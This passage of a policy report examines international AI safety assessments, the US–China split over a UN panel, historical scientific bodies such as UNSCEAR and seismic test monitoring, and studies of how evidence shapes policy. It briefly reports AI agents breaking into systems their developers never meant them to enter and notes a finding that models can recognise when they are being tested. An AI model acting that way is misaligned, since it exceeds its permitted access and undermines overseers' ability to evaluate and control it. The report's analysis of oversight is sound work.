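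The agreement clarifies the American objection to the UN panel. The United States takes the dangers seriously enough to want a warning line to Beijing, but it wants to discuss them directly with the one country whose models come close to its own, not in a forum where 193 countries have a say. China accepts both approaches. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) reports that in late September China was still open to international oversight of AI within the UN.

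### What the split has cost

The international assessments have lost little content. Most of their evidence about frontier models comes from American companies and researchers, who continue to publish it. Several UN panel members also still work at American institutions.

The assessments lack the evidence that American agencies collect. In June 2026 Trump signed an order that set up a classified process for deciding which models count as frontier models, and a voluntary scheme under which developers give the government up to 30 days' access before release. Tanner and colleagues note that the Treasury and two security agencies lead this work, while NIST, which is used to publishing its methods, has only a consulting role. International scientists would probably have seen little of this evidence even if the United States had voted for the panel, so secrecy may be hindering them more than the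 vote did.

Foreign access to the models has also become less certain. After the US government delayed the release of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, many countries in Pax Silica wanted reassurance that they could still use American frontier models. Testers share this worry because they cannot evaluate a model that its developer is not allowed to export. Britain seems to have avoided the worst of this problem by working closely with CAISI, but small countries have no such partnership.

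Neither the United States nor China is among the UN panel's donors, although China has called for the panel to serve developing countries. Fudan University notes that rich countries and a few foundations still fund most bodies of this kind, and argues that these bodies should not serve only their funders' agendas. China could reduce that risk by contributing to the panel.

The split probably does the most harm to how governments use the reports. The American delegation in Geneva did not have to explain which findings it rejected, so other countries could not answer it. Participants in the July meeting agreed that any multilateral forum would be more likely to make progress with the United States involved. A developing country that wants to require safety tests can still cite the UN panel to an American supplier, but the supplier can reply that its own government does not recognise the panel's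 role.

### Since the White House accord and the midterms

On 29 September 2026, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The companies agreed to use "independent auditors" to check whether their systems work as intended, and to try to stop their AI from breaking into other systems (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). The accord also covers internal controls and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026).

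The UN panel had published its brief on escaped agents eight days earlier, but there is no sign that the accord drew on it. The incidents and public opinion were reason enough for the accord. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that month, 73% of Americans worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and congressional elections were five weeks away. Even so, the administration had accepted, as the panel does, that agents can break into systems their developers never meant them to enter and that someone besides the developer should check for this.

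The White House said on 3 December that the companies would hire their auditors by the end of the month, Reuters reported. The minimum standards for internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start work before those standards are settled. The accord will create more evidence about American models, but international scientists will benefit only if the results are made public, not just shared with company boards and the White House.

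The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and the EU has renewed its push for a global agreement in the hope that a weaker Trump will be more willing to talk. Uuk, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that Commission President Ursula von der Leyen sees a chance to discuss global rules with Congress but expects it to take time. Canada has proposed an international Technology Stability Board for AI, and a group of campaigners, researchers and MEPs wants the EU to support it.

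Congress has limited power to change the American position. It can hold hearings, give CAISI more money and press federal agencies to publish their test results, which would help scientists elsewhere. But it cannot make the president endorse a report or change an American vote at the UN, and he can veto its bills. When the General Assembly reviews the panel's mandate in 2027, the American delegation will still take its instructions from the administration that voted against the panel's members in 2026.

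## How earlier scientific bodies fared between rival states

Rival governments have asked scientists for joint findings since the early Cold War. American and Soviet experts agreed fairly quickly about the dangers of nuclear fallout and, after a bad start, about how to detect underground nuclear tests. The European Union and the United States never agreed about hormones in beef, although they were allies reading much the same studies. Governments in the IPCC are now deadlocked over when to publish its next reports.

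| Case | What the experts agreed | What remained in dispute | Rule that followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fallout, 1955–63 | Even small doses of radiation could cause genetic harm | The size of the harm; whether to call for an end to tests | A ban on nuclear tests everywhere except underground |
| Underground tests, 1958–96 | How to record and share seismic data | At first, how often an explosion could pass for an earthquake | The monitoring system of the 1996 test ban treaty |
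| Hormones in beef, since the 1980s | The natural hormones can cause cancer at high enough doses | Whether oestradiol has a safe dose | A ban in the EU, approval in the US |
| IPCC's seventh assessment, since 2023 | Drafting continues on outlines that governments approved | When to publish | None yet |

### Fallout and the 1963 treaty

The UN General Assembly set up its Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation (UNSCEAR) in December 1955, with scientists from 15 countries, some in each bloc and some in neither. *From unscare to UNSCEAR* (Herran, 2013) traces the committee to an international controversy over the health effects of atmospheric nuclear tests. Some historians suspect that the governments testing weapons also saw a committee as a way to delay a decision.

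The committee's members unanimously adopted its first report, which came out in August 1958. According to N.Z. Press Association's *Stopping A-Tests Would Benefit Health*, they found that even the smallest amounts of radiation could cause genetic harm, and that a slow rise in fallout might injure many people before anyone identified the cause. They could not say how many, and wrote that their estimates might be too low or too high and that only more research would settle the question.

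The committee's members disagreed about what to say about bomb tests. The Soviet Union wanted the committee to call for an immediate end to tests and lost by ten votes to three. India proposed a milder sentence saying that tests were the main cause of the current rise in contamination, but this failed in a five-to-five tie. The United States voted for India's sentence, Britain voted against it and the Soviet Union abstained, so this vote did not split along bloc lines. The committee reported both failed proposals in footnotes.

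The agreed text came close to the Soviet position without adopting it. The committee wrote that ending contamination from nuclear explosions would "act to the benefit of human health", as would avoiding unnecessary medical exposure, but that decisions about controlling either lay outside its work. Soviet diplomats could quote the statement about health, while American diplomats could quote the reminder that scientists did not decide policy. The committee went a little further in its second report, in 1962, writing that a final end to tests would benefit present and future generations because nobody could protect people from worldwide fallout.

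The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) credits the two reports with laying the scientific grounds for the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed in August 1963. The treaty bans nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water, as well as underground explosions that spread radioactive debris beyond a country's borders. In the preamble, the three governments say they want to end radioactive contamination of the environment. Both the ban and this aim are consistent with the committee's findings.

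But the governments had other reasons. The Cuban missile crisis had frightened both sides in October 1962. The next month the General Assembly adopted a resolution that included a partial ban as a fallback, by 75 votes to none with 21 abstentions, as the US State Department's *Editorial Note* records. The test ban talks had stalled over inspections on Soviet territory. Premier Khrushchev hinted at accepting two or three a year, too few for the Americans. According to another IAEA account, the talks were deadlocked again in early 1963, until 34 US senators proposed a partial ban at the end of May.

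A partial ban avoided the problem of inspections, because each side could detect explosions in the air from outside the other's territory. Research on fallout helps explain why governments wanted to end atmospheric tests, and research on detection helps explain why they left underground tests legal. The nuclear powers carried out about one test a week for the next thirty years, most of them underground.

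### Detecting underground tests

To ban underground tests as well, governments needed a way to tell small explosions from earthquakes. According to the US National Science Foundation (NSF, 1996), a one-kiloton explosion produces a seismic event of about magnitude 4.25. Thousands of earthquakes each year are at least that large.

Experts from the Eastern and Western blocs met in Geneva in July and August 1958 to decide whether any system could catch a country that cheated on a nuclear test ban. The West sent a single team from four countries, and the East sent four separate delegations. In *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, the CIA official Scoville wrote that it was in practice a conference between the Soviet Union and the West.

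They agreed on a network of up to 170 land stations and about ten ships to pick up sound waves, seismic waves and radio signals and collect radioactive debris. They expected it to detect underground explosions of about five kilotons and to recognise about 90% of earthquakes of that size as earthquakes. Inspectors might have to visit the sites of the rest. According to *Geneva Report* (1958), in the New Zealand newspaper *The Press*, the system had no specific means of detecting explosions more than 30 to 50 kilometres above the ground.

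The experts had based their seismic findings on a single underground explosion, an American test called Rainier. President Eisenhower accepted their conclusions the day after the conference and offered to suspend tests for a year once talks began. The talks opened on 31 October.

That same month, the United States set off more underground explosions in the Hardtack II series. Their seismic signals were weaker than the experts had assumed, and harder to tell from earthquakes. The proposed network would perform about as well on 20-kiloton explosions as the experts had expected it to on five-kiloton ones. According to the US State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group*, James Fisk, who had led the Western team in Geneva, told senior officials that the new data were considerably more reliable than those from the Rainier test.

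American negotiators presented the data in January 1959, and the Soviet side refused for months to reopen a report that everyone had signed. It had some reason to be suspicious, since the same memorandum records an argument that it would look much better for the United States if the talks broke down over controls than over a link to general disarmament. The measurements were sound, but Soviet scientists had nothing to compare them with, because only the United States had made them, using its own explosions, and the Soviet Union had not yet tested a weapon underground.

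Scientists from both sides met again in Geneva late in 1959 and could not agree on what the new data meant. By then, American physicists had also calculated that exploding a bomb in a very large underground cavity might make its signal hundreds of times weaker. The seismologist Frank Press, who was on the US delegation, wrote that scientists had started the talks to lay a foundation for the diplomats (Press, in *Scientific Aspects of The Nuclear Test*), but that foundation had lasted less than six months.

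The most useful response was more seismology. In *Report of the Panel on Seismic Improvement*, Berkner, Benioff and colleagues urged the United States to set up sample detection networks and to give the world's existing seismic stations new instruments within a year, acting alone if necessary. The United States went on to equip more than 100 stations in dozens of countries, and geologists later used their records to confirm the theory of plate tectonics. Nobody built the network proposed in the 1958 report, but the failed talks did identify the right problems. In *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, Richards and Zavales conclude that the most important technical issues in monitoring a complete nuclear test ban had all become apparent by 1963.

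Sweden, which belonged to neither bloc, revived the joint work. According to Console's *The GSE Story*, it proposed international cooperation on seismic monitoring in March 1976, and the disarmament conference in Geneva set up the Group of Scientific Experts on 22 July. The group worked out what stations should record, how countries should send the data and what international centres should do with them. It did not have to decide whether a test ban was a good idea or whether a particular tremor was a bomb. A Committee on Disarmament document shows how practical the work was, with a draft operating manual for the data centres and instructions for a trial of the whole system.

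The group kept meeting after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan and through the arms build-up of the early 1980s. The Conference on Disarmament (1986) recorded the group's twenty-first session, chaired by Ola Dahlman of Sweden. Frode Ringdal, a Norwegian seismologist, was the group's scientific secretary for all twenty years, according to Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna in *NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban*.

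It also ran three trials. In 1984, 37 countries exchanged basic measurements from 75 stations. In 1991 they exchanged full recordings through four data centres, in Washington, Moscow, Stockholm and Canberra, and found the arrangement cumbersome. The last trial, in full operation from January 1995, used a single centre. By then diplomats were negotiating the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, and they could adopt a seismic system that was already running.

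The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is still not in force because it lacks ratification from nine of the 44 countries that must ratify it. The nine include the United States and China, which have not ratified it, and Russia, which withdrew its ratification. The treaty's monitoring network operates anyway and detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests.

### Hormones in beef

Many American farmers give cattle hormones to make them grow faster. The European Community banned the practice in the 1980s, after a scandal over a synthetic hormone in baby food, and from 1989 it refused to import beef from treated animals. The dispute that followed concerned six hormones, three natural and three synthetic.

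Europe's own experts did not clearly support the hormone ban. In 1982 a scientific group reported to the European Commission that the three natural hormones would not harm consumers if farmers used them properly, and asked for more data on two of the synthetic ones. The Commission cancelled the group's later meetings before the group could report on those two. In 1987 a joint expert committee of the World Health Organization (WHO) and the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) judged five of the six hormones safe when farmers followed good practice. Governments adopted international standards based on that work only in 1995, by 33 votes to 29 with seven abstentions.

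The main scientific question is how the natural hormone oestradiol causes cancer. If it acts only by stimulating cells through their hormone receptors, some doses should be too small to matter. If it also damages DNA directly, there may be no safe dose. In 1999 the WHO and FAO committee accepted that oestradiol could damage DNA, but attributed the cancers to its hormonal effect and set a safe daily intake of 0.05 micrograms per kilogram of body weight. The same year, the EU's scientific committee gave more weight to the DNA damage and concluded that nobody could set a safe limit.

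The United States and Canada had meanwhile challenged the ban at the World Trade Organization (WTO). Under a WTO agreement on food safety, a government that goes beyond an international standard must base its rule on a risk assessment. In January 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body ruled against the ban, but it gave governments a good deal of freedom in how they assess a risk:

- A government can choose a stricter level of protection than the international standard, including no added risk at all.
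- The assessment does not have to express the risk as a number or show that it exceeds some minimum.
- It can cover risks in ordinary life, such as farmers misusing a drug, as well as laboratory results.
- A government can act on a minority view if it comes from qualified and respected scientists.
- The evidence must address the particular risk in question, and it must reasonably support the rule.

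The ban failed on the last point. The EU's studies showed that the hormones could cause cancer, but they did not examine residues in meat from treated cattle. One expert estimated that such meat might give breast cancer to as many as one in a million women, but he did not base that figure on residue studies either. The EU also argued that farmers might misuse the hormones, but it had not assessed how likely that was, and it had no assessment at all for one of the six hormones.

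The EU kept its ban on hormone-treated beef, so from 1999 the WTO let the United States impose extra tariffs on $116.8 million of European trade a year, and Canada on C$11.3 million. The EU paid for 17 new studies, and in 2003 it made the ban on oestradiol permanent and the bans on the other five hormones provisional. It then argued that the tariffs should end. A WTO panel disagreed, but in 2008 the Appellate Body threw out the panel's main findings, partly because two of the panel's scientific advisers had worked on the WHO and FAO evaluations that the EU was contesting. The Appellate Body did not decide whether the new ban was lawful.

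The EU and the United States settled in 2009 without resolving the science, and each kept its own rule on hormones. The EU opened a duty-free quota for beef from untreated cattle, and the United States suspended its tariffs. Although the rulings had obliged the EU to produce better evidence, they could not make it accept a risk its voters did not want.

### The IPCC's timetable

At a meeting in China in February 2025, the countries in the IPCC approved outlines for the three main reports of its seventh assessment, on physical science, impacts, and cutting emissions, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 24–28 February 2025* (2025). The United States had pulled out days earlier, as Mohite (2025) notes in *Between urgency and inclusion*. But governments have failed to agree when to publish the reports, despite six meetings in a row since January 2024. In every earlier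 cycle they settled the dates within two years, as Carbon Brief's *Q&A* on the standoff shows.

They disagree because of the global stocktake, a review of progress that the Paris Agreement requires every five years. The next one ends in November 2028 and will inform countries' next climate targets. In October 2026, at a meeting in Addis Ababa, delegates narrowed the possible dates to four sets, listed by Bomzan (2026), in *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*:

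| Option | Physical science | Impacts | Cutting emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 2028 | July 2028 | September 2028 |
| 2 | May 2028 | September 2028 | February 2029 |
| 3 | May 2028 | April 2029 | July 2029 |
| 4 | April 2028 | July 2028 | October 2028 |

Under all four timelines, the physical science report would come out before the stocktake ends. The argument is about the other two reports, which bear more on who should cut emissions and who needs help.

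Basu (2026) reports in *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues* that many developed countries, the small island states and the least developed countries want all three IPCC reports in 2028. Saudi Arabia, Russia, India, China and Kenya want more time. They argue that overlapping reviews would overload small ministries, and that researchers in poorer countries need longer to publish work the IPCC can cite. Saudi Arabia adds that the IPCC's job is broader than supplying the global stocktake, and Russia called a schedule with two reports in 2029 the "ideal one".

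Their opponents reply that the reviews overlap so that experts can read two drafts together, and that the schedule is no tighter than the fifth assessment's. France has complained of attempts to slow the work down arbitrarily. Kari de Pryck, who studies the IPCC at the University of Geneva, told Carbon Brief that "clearly, there is obstruction" but that some of the concerns about inclusion are legitimate.

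Workload seems to explain some of the delay, but probably not all of it. When the Addis Ababa session resumed online in December, more than 30 African governments warned of unreliable power and internet connections, and a negotiator from Chad said fewer than ten African countries managed to take part, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026). Yet the least developed countries, which have some of the smallest ministries, mostly want the earlier dates.

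The December session ended early on the 4th with a partial budget for 2027, and governments put off a decision on the timetable until they meet in Singapore in March. The IPCC announced that its work could continue. Robert Vautard, a co-chair of the physical science report, called the announcement "optimistic" and even "misleading", according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026). Jim Skea, who chairs the IPCC, had said that everything could be published in time for the stocktake only if governments made a decision before the end of 2026. By his reckoning, at least one of the disputed reports will now probably miss the stocktake.

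If the IPCC's report missed the stocktake, it would matter less than some campaigners fear. Governments could cite other work, such as the UN Environment Programme's yearly reports on emissions, and even a report in the summer of 2028 would arrive after the stocktake's technical phase. But Bill Hare of Climate Analytics, a research institute, argues that weaker science would take the report's place. During the first stocktake, he says, IPCC authors were present to answer countries that played down how far their pledges fell short.

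The dispute also shows that when governments control the process, a few countries can hold up the reports without contesting any findings. Governments decide by consensus, and without an agreed budget the secretariat cannot spend even the money it already has. IISD's *IPCC 63 Reveals Entrenched Positions on AR7 Workplan* reports delegates' concern that governments are micromanaging the scientists who run the assessment.

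### What kept technical work alive

The Group of Scientific Experts had a narrow question, data from both blocs, joint exercises, and a task that both sides needed done. The shared need was probably the most important of these, because each superpower wanted to know about the other's tests whether or not it ever signed a treaty. The experts on beef had an even narrower question, but neither government needed their answer, because each already had a rule that suited its own farmers or consumers. In the IPCC, governments cannot agree on whether they need all the reports by 2028.

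Shared data matter most when a finding is unwelcome. If Soviet scientists had helped to record the Hardtack results, the results might still have upset the talks, but they would have been much harder to dismiss as a trick. In the later trials, every country could see the same signals, including the ones the system missed. The group could also drop the idea of four data centres because it had worked badly in the trials, without anybody having to win an argument about Washington and Moscow.

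But answering a narrow question did nothing to bring a test ban closer during the 1980s, and the seismologists' system became useful only when the Cold War ended and governments wanted a treaty. The seismologists may also have found it easier to cooperate because so little depended on their results at the time. In 1958, by contrast, every change in the experts' estimates altered how many inspections one side would demand and the other would have to accept.

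## What studies show about whether evidence changes decisions

Any claim that an assessment led to a rule is hard to test, because the rule may have been coming anyway. The 1963 test ban came after two UN reports on fallout, but it also came after the Cuban missile crisis, and nobody can observe what would have happened without the reports. Governments often commission a report when they are already inclined to act. Sometimes one event prompts both the report and the response, as the break-in at Hugging Face did in 2026. Comparing California's SB 53 with New York's bill helps a little, but that is only one comparison.

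Experiments avoid the problem by randomly choosing which officials hear about the research. They have shown that research can change officials' beliefs and sometimes their actions, though mostly on inexpensive policies that few people oppose.

### Experiments on mayors and officials

*How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment with 1,818 Brazilian mayors who attended a convention in 2016. The researchers invited a random 881 of them to a 45-minute session about letters that remind people to pay their taxes. The presenter described trials in which such letters had raised payment, showed an example and handed out a short summary. Between 15 and 24 months later, interviewers who did not know which mayors had been invited phoned the municipalities to ask whether they used reminders.

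About 32% of the uninvited municipalities adopted the policy. Attending the session raised that figure by 10.3 percentage points, with a standard error of 5.3, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to 21 points. Only 37.9% of the invited mayors attended, so an invitation raised adoption by about four points on average. The four-point effect is probably more relevant to anyone who commissions an assessment, because they can't make ministers read it.

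Reminder letters are also an easy policy to persuade mayors to adopt, because they cost little, offend almost nobody and bring in revenue that mayors want. A 45-minute talk would presumably be much less likely to lead to a rule that costs powerful companies money. Hjort and colleagues also cannot rule out that a recommendation without evidence would have worked just as well. But the session did seem to teach people about the letters' effect. More than a year later, mayors who had attended estimated it more accurately, and so did their tax staff, who had not attended.

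In a second experiment, 764 Brazilian officials estimated how much a programme for young children would improve test scores, then saw the result of a real study. On average, their estimates moved towards the result, although about a quarter of officials did not change theirs at all. They gave larger studies more weight, but not nearly enough by the usual statistical standard. A study in Colombia had about 11 times as many participants as one in Jamaica. Under simple assumptions, officials should have given it about 11 times as much weight relative to their existing beliefs, but they gave it 1.8 times as much.

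Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, studied how people handle uncertainty. They surveyed 400 people, mostly at World Bank and Inter-American Development Bank workshops and offices. About a fifth were policymakers, and the rest were researchers or aid agency staff. Each person estimated how much a programme would raise school enrolment, saw hypothetical results that were better or worse than expected, and estimated again.

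The standard rule for combining old beliefs with new evidence is:

new estimate = old estimate + k × (result − old estimate)

Here k is the weight on the new result, normally between 0 and 1. Someone who expected a gain of two points, saw a gain of four and gave it a weight of 0.5 would now expect three. The weight should be larger when the person was unsure to begin with or when the result is precise, but it should not depend on whether the news is good.

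In practice, people gave good news a weight 0.17 higher than bad news when Vivalt and Coville allowed for some noise in the answers. When they kept only answers with a weight between 0 and 1, the difference fell to 0.08 and could have been chance. People also seemed to pay too little attention to how precise a result was, though that estimate is even noisier. In a simulation, a typical respondent who had seen six studies would expect a gain of 4.5 points instead of the correct 4.1, and would be overconfident, with a range of plausible effects 31% too narrow.

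Hjort and colleagues tested for a bias towards good news among Brazilian officials and did not find one, so it is unsettled whether policymakers have this bias. It is also unclear what counts as good news to an AI regulator. The neglect of precision matters more for AI regulation. If the UN panel added confidence ratings to its findings, as it probably should, some ministers would give them little attention. Presenting precision differently may help, since Vivalt and Coville found that people responded better to a study's sample size than to an equivalent margin of error.

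Officials also care where evidence comes from. In *Local Knowledge, Formal Evidence, and Policy Decisions*, Vivalt, Coville and KC (2024) asked policymakers to choose between programmes that differed in their estimated effects and in who supported them. The policymakers would accept an effect on enrolment 5.4 percentage points smaller if a local expert recommended the programme, and 6.4 points smaller if the evidence came from their own country. Most such programmes raise enrolment by less than 5.4 points. This preference for local sources may be one reason California's legislators relied on a report by Californian academics when an international one covered much of the same science.

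### What American cities did with their own trials

DellaVigna, Kim and Linos (2023), in *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*, examined governments that had tested a change themselves, unlike the Brazilian mayors, who heard about other people's research. Between 2015 and 2019, 30 American cities ran 73 randomised trials with the Behavioural Insights Team, a group that applies psychology to public services. Most tested a new letter or email, such as a simpler notice about an unpaid traffic fine. City staff helped design each trial, and legal and political objections had mostly been dealt with before it began.

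Starting in March 2021, the researchers asked every department whether it had adopted the new version. Departments had done so after 20 of the 73 trials (27%).

| What differed between the trials | Share adopted |
|---|---|
| Result | 25% if negative; 25% if positive but not statistically significant; 30% if positive and significant |
| Size of the effect | 17% in the bottom third; 38% in the top third |
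| City's contact for the trial | 19% if the person had left; 33% if still employed there |
| Type of message | 12% if created for the trial (6 of 52); 67% if the city already sent one (14 of 21) |

A city was almost as likely to adopt a version of a message that had done worse than the old one as a version that had clearly worked. Adoption seemed to differ more by size of effect, but with so few trials, that difference could be due to chance. Whether the message was new or existing mattered far more. Researchers and behavioural specialists predicted a gap of 11 percentage points in adoption rates between new and existing messages, but the actual gap was 55 points.

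DellaVigna and colleagues attribute this gap mainly to organisational inertia. If a city already sent a letter, somebody had the job of sending it and only needed to change the words. A new letter continued after the trial only if somebody decided to keep sending it, and usually nobody did. Printing costs do not explain the gap, because it was similar for online messages. Differences between well-run and badly run cities do not explain it either, because it also appeared within the same city. However, whether a message was new or already in use was not random, so departments that already sent letters may have cared more about the subject.

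Forgetting did not explain the limited adoption either, since staff who said they remembered a trial's result were right in 14 of 15 cases. When DellaVigna and colleagues asked city employees what would help them adopt successful messages, a key answer was priority from their leaders, while stronger evidence and simple reminders came last. The cities had achieved about a third of the improvement possible from adopting everything that worked.

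Letters about parking fines are very different from laws on frontier models, but some of the AI cases fit the same pattern. British financial authorities could respond to the tests of Claude Mythos Preview within weeks by relying on existing rules, whereas delegates in Geneva had no procedure for acting on what they heard. Requiring a named official to review a rule every year may increase an assessment's influence more than spending another year strengthening its evidence.

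### Assessments that governments ignored

Researchers cannot randomly assign a body like the IPCC to some countries and not others, so the Global Environmental Assessments project, a research programme of the late 1990s and early 2000s, compared cases. *Evaluating the Influence of Global Environmental Assessments* (Clark, Mitchell and Cash, 2006) introduces the project's main volume of case studies. The volume includes failures as well as successes, which makes it more useful than a collection of famous successes, because successes alone cannot show what the failures lacked.

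Several climate change assessments in the 1970s and early 1980s had little effect, but one from a 1985 meeting in Villach, Austria, transformed the international debate. Wendy Torrance, who studied these assessments, attributes the difference largely to changes in politics rather than in the assessments themselves. Stacy VanDeveer similarly concluded that governments in Central and Eastern Europe grew more receptive to acid rain assessments as their political circumstances changed.

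Other chapters compare how different audiences responded. Global reports on climate and biodiversity had much less influence in India than in rich countries. In Maine and Hawaii, projections of sea-level rise had little direct effect on coastal policy but contributed to gradual changes in how people approached the subject. Some farmers in Zimbabwe used seasonal rainfall forecasts to decide what to plant, while others ignored them.

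The researchers initially expected a report's influence to depend mostly on its content and its authors' links with policymakers. Partway through, they decided to study the whole process of producing and discussing an assessment, and concluded that its users had to find it salient and legitimate as well as credible. They therefore advise practitioners to concentrate on the process, involve the people affected, and expect influence to take time.

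That advice is somewhat at odds with the chapters on Villach and acid rain. If politics largely determined when governments listened, an assessment could follow all the advice and still be ignored for a decade. The UN's AI panel should publish its rules and consult more widely, but doing so might not change the American vote. Better procedures would probably help most by ensuring that a trusted report is ready when a government starts looking for one.

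The project also broadened what it counted as influence. At first the researchers looked for policies that governments would not otherwise have adopted. They later included changes in who took part in a debate, what participants believed and how they described the problem. The broader definition is more realistic, and without it the coastal projections would have looked like a complete failure. But it makes it harder to show that an assessment failed, since almost any large assessment changes somebody's beliefs. Clark and colleagues acknowledge the limits of their work, writing that they meant to "articulate and explore propositions—rather than test hypotheses".

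### What citation counts miss

Counting references is an easier way to look for influence. Researchers can use Overton, a large database of policy documents, to find the scientific papers those documents cite. According to *Evidence for studying interactions between science and policy* (2026), 31.0% of think tank documents in the database cite at least one piece of research, as do 20.9% of those from intergovernmental organisations. Government documents have the lowest average number of references, mainly because so many have none.

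Governments may use science more than their citations suggest, because statutes rarely have footnotes and an official may learn about a finding from a briefing or a phone call. As *Science cited in policy documents* (2024) explains, Overton also defines policy documents broadly and includes work by think tanks and campaign groups, so a paper can collect a hundred "policy citations" without any government having used it.

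A citation does not show why a source was cited. Both supporters and opponents of SB 53 cited the Californian report, and a simple count would treat all of these citations as evidence of influence. Officials can also make a decision and add the citation months later.

Direct counts also miss influence that passes through another document, as the International AI Safety Report's influence on SB 53 probably did. Researchers can trace some of these chains because many policy documents cite one another. They usually learn more by comparing drafts of a bill from before and after a report, as with SB 53, though this is slower.

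Both Overton studies cover all areas of policy. A citation count designed for AI laws would need to record whether each citation supports a duty, opposes one, supplies a definition or appears in a preamble only for show. It would also need to cover committee analyses and lobbyists' letters, which contain much of the argument about evidence.

### Experiments and surveys on AI policy

Research on how legislators respond to evidence about AI has so far shown more about their attention and opinions than about their decisions. For *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) worked with an AI think tank to email the offices of more than 7,300 US state legislators. Some emails gave expert information about AI policy, some told a story, and the rest only described the think tank. One story was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of face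 recognition software.

Compared with the plain email, expert information raised engagement by 28% and stories raised it by 34%. These are relative increases, so if 10 in 100 offices would have responded to the plain email, about 13 would have responded to either of the others. An ethical framing worked as well as an economic one. Engagement was higher in more professional legislatures and in states with less experience of AI policy, where outside information may be most useful.

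Engagement meant clicking on the fact sheet or story, or registering for or attending a webinar, according to an account of the experiment on The Living Library. These actions don't show that a legislator would vote for a bill, and an assistant may have done the clicking. The experiment does show that legislators' offices will look at expert material on AI sent to them. It also suggests that the scientists who write assessments, who tend to distrust anecdotes, could illustrate a finding with a real case without losing readers.

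The result may not hold now that the subject is more political. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2025) examines how AI policy in state legislatures became partisan after first appearing bipartisan. A legislator whose party has taken a position has more to lose by changing their mind, and an expert from a body that the party distrusts may make them less receptive to the evidence.

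Surveys can track such changes but have trouble explaining them. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) reports surveys of 524 local elected officials in spring 2022 and 504 a year later, which allowed a comparison of opinion before and after the release of ChatGPT made AI a public issue. But officials had used ChatGPT, read the news and heard from voters in the meantime, so the surveys could not show how any particular piece of research had affected their views.

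Industry may also influence decisions earlier, by shaping the research that assessments review. Bommasani points out that AI companies have a clear interest in policy and that NeurIPS depends heavily on their money. The companies also employ many of the people who attend the conference and some of those who run it. These ties are a reason to look for bias, but they do not show how much there is. A direct test would compare the results of company-funded and independent studies that address the same question about the same models, such as how often a safeguard fails.

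### How to test the influence of an AI assessment

The effect of the International AI Safety Report on legislation is hard to isolate. The 2026 edition dropped bias, privacy and copyright, so researchers could compare the number of bills on those subjects with the number on the risks it still covered, before and after February 2026. But AI agents broke into several companies' systems that summer, and this comparison could not separate the effect of the report from the effect of that news.

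*Policymakers follow informed expertise*, published by the Niskanen Center, describes an experiment that the political scientist Adam Zelizer ran in a southern state legislature, where he worked for a caucus and met about 75 legislators. He prepared briefings on 16 real bills and gave each legislator four, chosen at random. This let him compare support for the same bill between legislators who had been briefed on it and those who had not.

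An AI version could start with 12 provisions that a legislature is likely to consider, each related to a finding in the UN panel's report or the Safety Report. For example, compulsory outside testing could be paired with the finding that models can recognise when they are being tested. Each legislator would get short briefings on four provisions. Legislators not briefed on a provision would be the comparison group for it, so every legislator would still receive some briefings.

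Half of the briefings would attribute a finding to the international assessment, and the other half would present it in the same words but name the original study as the source. This would separate the influence of the assessment from that of the evidence in it, which none of the experiments above can do.

The main outcome should be whether the public record shows that the legislator sponsored, co-sponsored or voted for the provision within a year. The researchers would publish their list of provisions and scoring rules in advance, and the scorers would not know which briefing each legislator had received. A survey of beliefs would be worth adding, but only as a secondary measure.

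If 10% of legislators would normally back a provision, the study would need about 130 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 15%, assuming each person's decisions were independent. They would not be entirely independent, so 200 participants would be safer. Comparing the two kinds of source would take several hundred legislators, and therefore more than one state. Legislators would also talk to one another, which would make the briefings look less effective than they were.

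The study would miss any influence that takes longer than a year, and it would provide little evidence about presidents or diplomats. But a legislature could take part without delaying any bills, and the bodies that write the assessments would learn whether their names add to the evidence's influence.
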